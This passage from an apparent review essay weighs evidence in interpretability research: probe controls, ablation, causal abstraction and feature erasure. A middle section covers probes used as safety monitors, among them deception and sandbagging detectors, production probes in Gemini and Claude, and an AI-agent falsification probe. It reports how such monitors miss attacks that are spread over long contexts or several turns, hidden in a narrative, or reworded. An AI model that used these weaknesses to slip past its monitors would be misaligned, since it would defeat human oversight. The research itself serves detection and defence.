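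A defender can accept all of this, because the narrow claim doesn't require the network to use the feature. However, the objection weakens the part of the claim about location. A probe shows that a feature is readable in one place, but the same feature may be readable in many others, and a high score doesn't identify the place that matters. A probe's largest weights also don't reliably identify the units that the network relies on.

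### Controls for the probe

A positive result is informative to the extent that the probe could have failed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the best-known check, measuring selectivity with a control task. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

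| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy, but the control shows that the 1,000-unit probe could have done nearly as well on labels with no grammatical information. The control also changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both the grammatical task and the control task.

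Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check, and treat a high value as a sign that the activations encode the property. Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with selectivity when probing a model by prompting it. The prompting probe reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels, which may be wrong when the model contributes to learning them.

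Later researchers have adapted the idea to test for the particular shortcuts that concern them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch them in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain the results.

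Description-length probing handles memorisation differently, by counting the bits it requires. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. If the labels follow a simple rule, the sender can transmit the rule and a few corrections, but if they are random, the sender has to transmit almost all of them. The description length is therefore short when the feature is easy to read from the activations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) credits Voita and Titov with deriving training objectives from this idea, which turn out to be the usual cross-entropy loss and some variants. Two probes with equal accuracy can have quite different description lengths, so the method is one way to measure how easily a feature can be extracted.

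Probes trained on small datasets need a more basic check. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a linear probe separates 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones, using activations with about 4,096 dimensions. A flat boundary can divide 48 points in that many dimensions in almost any way, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts means very little. The study therefore trains "null probes" on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If these score as well as the political probe, its accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to politics.

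### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave film reviews to an untrained BERT with random weights, and a simple probe on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

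Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many random versions of itself. If T is the probe's score and B the number of random networks, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer reaches the usual 5 per cent level only if it beats all 20.

Probes for sentiment scored well above chance on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, the middle layers passed the test. The team also probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places, using a control that kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later weights. The final layers passed. The test therefore rules out some apparent discoveries but not others.

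The result is less damaging to the narrow claim than the comparison with a salmon suggests. A dead fish has no information about the photographs, but a random network has plenty about its input, because its layers transform the words without necessarily erasing them. Reviews that contain *wonderful* will tend to leave different traces from reviews that contain *dreadful*. When a probe reads sentiment from such a network, the information can really be there, but this doesn't show that training put it there or that the network has a concept of sentiment. The sentiment result is also a null result, from 1,000 reviews and activations averaged over each text, and the trained network did show a growing advantage over the random networks in its later layers. It therefore doesn't show that training did nothing for sentiment.

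Intervention methods have this problem too. Causal abstraction methods match a proposed algorithm to a network's internals by intervening on them. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can in general produce explanations even for random networks. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for both probing and interventions.

### Shifted data

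A probe may also pass every check on one dataset because it learned a quirk of that dataset. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.98 for deception probes within the first 15 to 20 per cent of layers in four Gemma 3 models. Such high scores in early layers suggest that the probes may be detecting the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) rather than deception. The study therefore excludes the first 30 per cent of layers when selecting the best one. This seems to me only a partial fix, since later layers can still hold information about the prompt.

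Testing probes on different data is more revealing. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes in three new settings, where they scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the new settings themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The information was therefore present in the new settings, but the original probes had not found a general direction for deception.

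### Probes as monitors

Someone who only wants to detect a state often doesn't need to know whether the network uses the information. A barometer helps forecast storms without affecting them. Similarly, a developer who wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks needs a readable signal that tracks such requests with an acceptable error rate.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to the use of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The team trained probes on short prompts and conversations given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on several kinds of data, including prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The table compares two of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify the same requests.

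| Error rate (%) | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed long-context attacks | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Missed attacks hidden in a narrative | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

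The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short malicious request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. Its success shows that the activations contained the information even though the linear probe failed almost completely on long prompts. The selected probe also uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model, because Gemini has already computed the activations.

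*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a linear probe that screens exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute, and the combined system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system therefore cleared more than 99 per cent of the exchanges the probe escalated. That error rate would be unacceptable for a probe acting alone, but it is tolerable for a first stage that uses little compute. In an earlier test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to defeat the safeguards, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks, at a threshold that refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

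A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds that monitoring requires. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979. It detects 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allows false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allows 1 per cent. Even at the 1 per cent rate, a harmless run of 50 turns would set off at least one alarm about 39 per cent of the time if errors were independent.

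That study also separates monitoring from explanation unusually clearly. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore could not have been reading the state that produced the falsification. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly does not treat a gain in prediction as evidence that monitors in general have access to a privileged or causal state.

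The hardest objection for me to answer is that a monitor may not need activations at all. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. On familiar data, activation monitors had a nearly perfect AUROC of at least 0.998. The team then reworded requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. A linear probe at the end of the request fell to 0.809, while a similar classifier given only a standard numerical summary of the text scored 0.794. At the false-alarm rate of the models' own refusals, the probe caught 31.5 per cent of harmful requests, while the models refused 32.1 per cent.

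Reading the activations just before the reply worked better, and one monitor caught 44 per cent. But its score tracked whether each model was about to refuse. Such a monitor is least useful when a model readily helps with something harmful, which is when a developer needs it most. Part of the gain was also an artefact of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. When the team audited 135 harmful requests that this method had counted as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help.

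Comparing activation monitors with text classifiers is fair because, by the data processing inequality, activations contain no information about a request that isn't already in its text. An activation monitor is therefore worth using only if it uses less compute or makes that information easier to extract. Mishra and colleagues found one clear case of easier extraction. On harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive justification, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class beat the comparable text classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 AUROC.

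## The case that neither kind of evidence is stronger in itself

On a third view, neither kind of evidence has a fixed strength. A result counts for or against a hypothesis to the extent that it is more or less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That difference depends on the error rates of the particular test, and the hypothesis being tested may be narrower than the one the researcher wants to assert. Both a null ablation and a successful probe can therefore be decisive in one experiment and almost worthless in another.

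### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that component C carries feature F. A probe on C would succeed with probability 0.95 if C carries F, and with probability 0.70 if it does not, because features are often readable from components that do nothing with them. If the probe succeeds, Bayes' theorem gives

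P(C carries F | success) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25

Success was likely either way, so it barely moves the estimate. Now suppose the researcher ablates C instead, and that a null result has probability 0.05 if C carries F and 0.95 if it does not. After a null,

P(C carries F | null) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.01 / 0.77 ≈ 0.013

The apparent clear advantage of ruling out depends on the 0.05, which is the rate of false nulls (null results from components that do carry the feature). If other components often compensate for the loss of C, the rate might be 0.50, and the same null result would leave a probability of about 0.12. The table adds the other results the researcher might have got.

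| Result | Probability if C carries F | Probability if it does not | Estimate, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Probe fails | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Null ablation | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.013 |
| Ablation has an effect | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Null ablation, compensation common | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Ablation has an effect, compensation common | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

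The ratio of the two probabilities in each row determines how far the result moves the odds. A null ablation divides the odds that C carries F by 19 when false nulls are rare, but only by 1.9 when half of all carriers give a null. A successful probe multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so the ablation is then only somewhat stronger evidence, and at a false-null rate of 0.70 the two are about equally strong.

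A better probe would overtake the ablation sooner. If controls cut the chance of a misleading success from 0.70 to 0.10, a success would multiply the odds by 9.5 and raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.70. Under compensation, an ablation effect is still fairly strong evidence, multiplying the odds by 10, but a null result becomes weak evidence. In a network that compensates a lot, ablation is therefore better at ruling components in than at ruling them out, as long as it rarely causes unrelated damage.

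Researchers seldom know these rates, and they vary between versions of a method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons, so a single false-null rate for "ablation" would mean little.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a test with very low error rates supports only the claim it tests. Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers often don't state what that claim is.

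Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Associational claims, at the bottom, are about whether A helps predict B. Interventional claims, in the middle, are about whether changing A changes B, usually on average. Counterfactual claims, at the top, are about whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

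Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. An example of a counterfactual claim is that a certain change in activation would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that got past its safeguards.

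Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly. For a probe, this is how well the feature can be decoded. For an ablation, it is usually the average change in some measure of behaviour over a given set of prompts under a given replacement. They also want researchers to say how far the evidence narrows down the hypotheses, which is often only to an equivalence class, a set whose members the available tests cannot distinguish.

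When the estimand is an average effect, a null ablation result can miss a component that the network uses. Suppose that removing a component raises the log-probability of the right verb by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the component affected the output on every sentence. The average alone shows that overall performance did not depend on the component, but not that the network did not use it.

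Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as counterfactual because it concerns what the model would have done on a given input without the component. They add that answering this takes a model of what stays fixed. The problem is easier in neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component, while nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. The researcher must still choose whether to let later components respond to the ablation or hold them at their original values. These two methods can give different answers when later components compensate.

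Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing the level that each method could support with the level that the wording suggested. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The comparison relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The team attributes the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

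Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, concentrate on the assumptions that connect a result to a causal conclusion. Economists who claim that a policy caused an outcome are expected to state such assumptions so that others can attack them. Lin and Liu list three for studies that combine probing with ablation:

- the feature sits in individual neurons or a small subspace;
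- the ablation removes all of it;
- the change in behaviour reflects the feature and not something else.

They warn that a null effect may mean the feature is distributed, not absent. For activation patching, they add the assumption that the edit does not activate dormant parallel circuits. These caveats overlap heavily with the auxiliary assumptions required for a null ablation result to refute anything.

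Lin and Liu audited ten papers from work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them.

| Question about the paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could falsify its causal claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a validation score as causal support? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

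A paper was marked "Yes" in the top row only if it had a section devoted to the assumptions. Both papers that clearly separated validation scores from causal support were critiques of existing methods.

In a larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for such assumptions, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. These figures deserve less weight than the sample size suggests, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on identification assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu do not present the counts as estimates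 for the whole field, and their argument for disclosure does not depend on such estimates.

They propose a protocol in which researchers state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, say what would count against each one, and explain how the conclusion changes if one fails. Someone reporting that layer 10 of BERT does not carry grammatical number at the noun would have to say that the erasure was checked only against linear probes. If number survived in a nonlinear form, they could conclude only that agreement does not need linearly readable number there. That finding would still be useful, and its strength would no longer depend on whether it is called positive or negative.

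### Testing what a component computes

Causal abstraction tests a detailed hypothesis about what a component computes, which neither a probe nor an ablation does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network and a simple algorithm as two causal models. To test whether the algorithm is an accurate simplification of the network, the researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then changes corresponding parts and checks whether the two models respond alike.

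The usual way to change activations is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues also call an interchange intervention. The network processes one input, the base, and the replacement activation comes from another, the source. The theory adds a prediction, derived from the algorithm, of what every swap will do.

They illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle; triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle; triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match. Suppose a researcher copies the component that supposedly records "the first pair matches" from the source run into the base run. If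 the network follows the algorithm, both pairs should now count as mismatched and its answer should switch to "true", even though that is wrong for the base input.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four neurons for each of the two comparisons. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for every combination. For networks that only approximate an algorithm, researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In a trained network, the algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate neurons, so researchers usually search for a rotation of the activation space that separates them.

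A high score is positive evidence that is hard to obtain, because the hypothesis must correctly predict which swaps will change the answer, which will not, and what the new answer will be. A component that only contains the information would fail many of these tests, and so would one whose removal only breaks the network. But a score near 50 per cent on a balanced true-or-false task is no better than guessing.

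Ablation is the simplest case of the same method, because the algorithm needs only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the component has been ablated. When the switch is off, the algorithm copies the network's normal behaviour. When it is on, the algorithm produces a specified impairment on the relevant inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere, which amounts to a matching constraint. No variable represents the feature or its possible values. Geiger and colleagues write that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not describe how.

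Ablating the "first pair matches" neurons, for instance, might ruin the network's accuracy whether they record if the shapes match, which shapes they are, or how many are triangles. Interchange interventions, the most specific of the three methods, can separate these hypotheses because they give the component a meaningful value instead of an empty one. A positive result from an interchange intervention can therefore be much more informative than a null ablation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ruling out is stronger in general.

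### When many explanations pass

High accuracy under interchange interventions would settle what a network computes if only one algorithm and one alignment could achieve it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between network and algorithm does not reveal where the network represents each variable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured how bad the problem can be, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

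Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept every circuit that had perfect accuracy, which left 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

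The algorithm-first search tested two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. One checks that at least one input is true but not both. The other checks whether A is true without B or B is true without A. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, under a total of 159 different alignments.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

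Some of this multiplicity is trivial. Adding an idle neuron to a working circuit yields another working circuit, and few people would call the two rival explanations. But preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and the two XOR algorithms differ in their intermediate steps.

Tiny logic networks are also very different from language models, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, though they could not search its earlier layers. Later studies also found multiple valid circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports them in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained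 models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, which suggests that the problem depends on the input as well as the network.

Whether the alternative circuits matter depends on whether they do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that its structurally different circuits implement identical functions. If so, a researcher who reports one of them has described the computation correctly and is wrong only in calling its location unique. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, concludes that its circuits changed with reasonable choices of analysis and were not functionally interchangeable, so choosing one would mean choosing one account of the model over another.

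An argument by elimination is meant to leave one candidate. In the XOR network, the criteria rejected many circuits but left thousands, so the tests could not single one out even with every circuit on the list. The algorithm-first search also shows that a candidate can be the only survivor because its rivals were never listed. Someone who had thought of only one of the two XOR algorithms would have found a perfect alignment, seen no rival, and concluded that the network used that algorithm.

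An explanation that survives testing in one network also doesn't automatically carry over to another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and tried interchange interventions on every set of hidden units. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the variable, with interventions succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

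### Alignments that can fit anything

The XOR experiments eliminated some candidates but left too many. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that elimination can fail altogether when researchers place no limit on the alignment map, the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. Most researchers use rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some features may be encoded nonlinearly.

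Their theorem states that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that performs the task. It makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order;
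- the network solves the task.

Roughly, since the activations in a layer determine the input, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from them and calculate whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the map can look up an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm calls for. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, while the network only stores the input and produces outputs.

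The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records who the giver is. With nonlinear maps, Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every step, including before training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

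In the earlier calculation, a test that every hypothesis passes has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If researchers list ten algorithms for a task and allow any map, all ten pass, so the test rules none out. If they allow only linear maps, they may be able to rule out all but one. But the remaining algorithm is then only the one that fits *linearly*, and the network might actually use one of the rejected algorithms, encoded nonlinearly. The choice between simple and powerful probes involves the same trade-off.

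One reason not to give up on the method is that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences provide clear examples. Linear maps may therefore be a reasonable default for language models, but they are not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can also imitate a hypothesised variable by linking features causally unrelated to it.

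The other reason is that the perfect alignments did not generalize well. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A map can therefore fail a test on new names, which gives the test back some of its value as evidence.

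### What a shorter list is worth

A defender of elimination can accept all of this and reply that narrowing the list of candidates is still progress. Few sciences identify the true mechanism in a single step, and a researcher who has excluded four of five candidates knows more than one who has excluded none.

Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose that exactly one of five components carries F, each is equally likely to be the carrier, and the outcomes of separate ablations are independent given which component carries F. A null ablation of one component raises the probability for each of the others from 0.20 to about 0.25, almost exactly as much as a successful probe would have raised it for one of them. Null ablations of four components raise the probability for the fifth to 0.83, but only to 0.32 if the false-null rate is 0.50. Both the 0.83 and the 0.32 assume that the carrier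 is one of the five.

Some purposes don't require narrowing the list of candidate explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if each allows people to predict or control the network. A developer who wants to delete components without harming grammatical agreement can rely on a null ablation without knowing where number is represented, as long as the deletion is the one that was tested. But someone who wants to correct the model's representation of number has to know which remaining explanation is right, so a list of thousands of candidates, like the one left for the XOR network, would be little help.

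The reply works reasonably well against the XOR experiments, where the tests ruled out at least some candidate algorithms. It works against the result on alignment maps only if researchers restrict the maps before they see which algorithms survive, and have a reason that doesn't depend on the surviving algorithms to think the restriction holds for the network.

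## Whether the ablation removed its target

A null ablation counts against a component only if the ablation removed the feature from it. Overwriting the whole component with a constant guarantees this, because a constant contains no information about the input. But projecting out the direction a probe found often leaves the feature in place.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses a two-coordinate example to show how a feature can survive ablation. Suppose a feature y is either 0 or 1 and a layer stores it twice, so that its activation is h = (y, y). The probe needs only one copy and has learned to read the first coordinate. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The original probe now gives the same answer for every input, but a new probe trained on the edited activations reads y perfectly from the second coordinate.

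If the later layers read the first copy, accuracy collapses, and a researcher would normally conclude that the network needs the feature. If they read the second, nothing changes, and the researcher would conclude that it does not. Yet y is still available in both cases, so Jiang argues that neither result shows whether the network needs it. The collapse is some evidence of use, since it suggests that later layers were reading the first copy. But unchanged accuracy is compatible with a network that depends entirely on y, so incomplete removal is a more serious problem for null results than for effects.

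### Refitting the probe

To see how often this happens, Jiang trained small networks on three tasks. In the parity task, the network tracks whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, which gives six possible answers. In the bracket task, it reports how deeply the current position is nested. The networks had four layers and came in five architectures: a transformer; Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state instead of using attention; and LSTM and GRU, two older recurrent designs. Jiang trained each architecture four times on each task.

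After projecting out a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In the transformer's first layer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In Mamba's last layer on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks, and both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity. Probes with several classes use several directions, but deleting all of them did not remove the feature either.

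For a more thorough removal, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020) that works like the repeated erasure of grammatical number in BERT. The full test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on a layer's activations and project out its direction.
2. Repeat with a new probe each time until no linear probe beats chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a limit (100 in the small networks).
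3. Run the network with all these directions deleted at that layer, and measure its accuracy on the task.
4. Delete the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

Jiang measures the damage as a relative loss,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so a parity network that falls from 100 to 75 per cent, where chance is 50, has a relative loss of 0.5. The table gives averages for some of the small networks. Chance accuracy for a probe is 0.50 on parity, 0.17 on permutations and 0.09 on brackets.

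| Task and network | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe | Relative loss | Relative loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutations, Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
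| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

Deleting a single direction reduced relative accuracy on parity and permutations by at most 4.9 per cent, which suggested that the networks hardly used these features. INLP reversed that conclusion, reducing relative accuracy by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task. However, an appendix to the paper gives single-direction losses on parity of about 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer. These are hard to reconcile with the 4.9 per cent maximum, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

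The bracket results are harder to interpret, because the layer has only 128 dimensions and deleting 100 directions at random is destructive too. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.829 when Jiang deleted the probes' directions and 0.038 when Jiang deleted random ones.

Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its relative accuracy and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, while each lost less than 0.03 from random deletions. Deleting one direction from Mamba's most readable layer had lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was also often incomplete, and across the parity and bracket tasks, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before INLP reached its limit. Jiang therefore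 treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure.

One small Mamba network gave a null result that can support an argument by elimination. INLP erased parity from its last layer by removing 23 directions, after which a new probe scored 0.514 and the network solved the task as well as before. The network evidently did not need linearly readable parity at that layer. No other small network kept its accuracy after a complete erasure.

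Sometimes an ablation misses its target for more mundane reasons. Software for Mamba returns a layer's output separately from the residual stream it will be added to, so a researcher may train the probe on one and edit the other. A probe may also find a direction along which the activations barely vary, so that deleting that direction changes almost nothing. Jiang found this in the pretrained Mamba on parity, where the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one.

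### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

If probes and ablations measured the same thing, deleting a feature should do the most harm in the layer where it is easiest to read. Jiang compared the two on the bracket task by deleting a single probe direction in each layer of three pretrained models. The table numbers layers from zero and gives relative losses in per cent.

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
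|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy, which peaked at about 99 per cent, would have led to the last or nearly the last layer every time. In Mamba, deleting the direction there had almost no effect, while deleting it four layers earlier removed nearly half of the relative accuracy.

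This comparison uses the single-direction ablation that Jiang shows does not remove a feature. It therefore measures where each model is most sensitive to losing one direction, which may not be where it relies most on the feature. The gap between the most readable layer and the layer where ablation does the most damage may also be specific to the task. On parity, the two were the same layer in Pythia-160M, although the damage there was small and varied widely between runs.

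### What erasure methods guarantee

Before Jiang's study, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already erased features from a model and observed how it behaved. In *Amnesic Probing*, they used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any edit, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent when the words were visible in the input.

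| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

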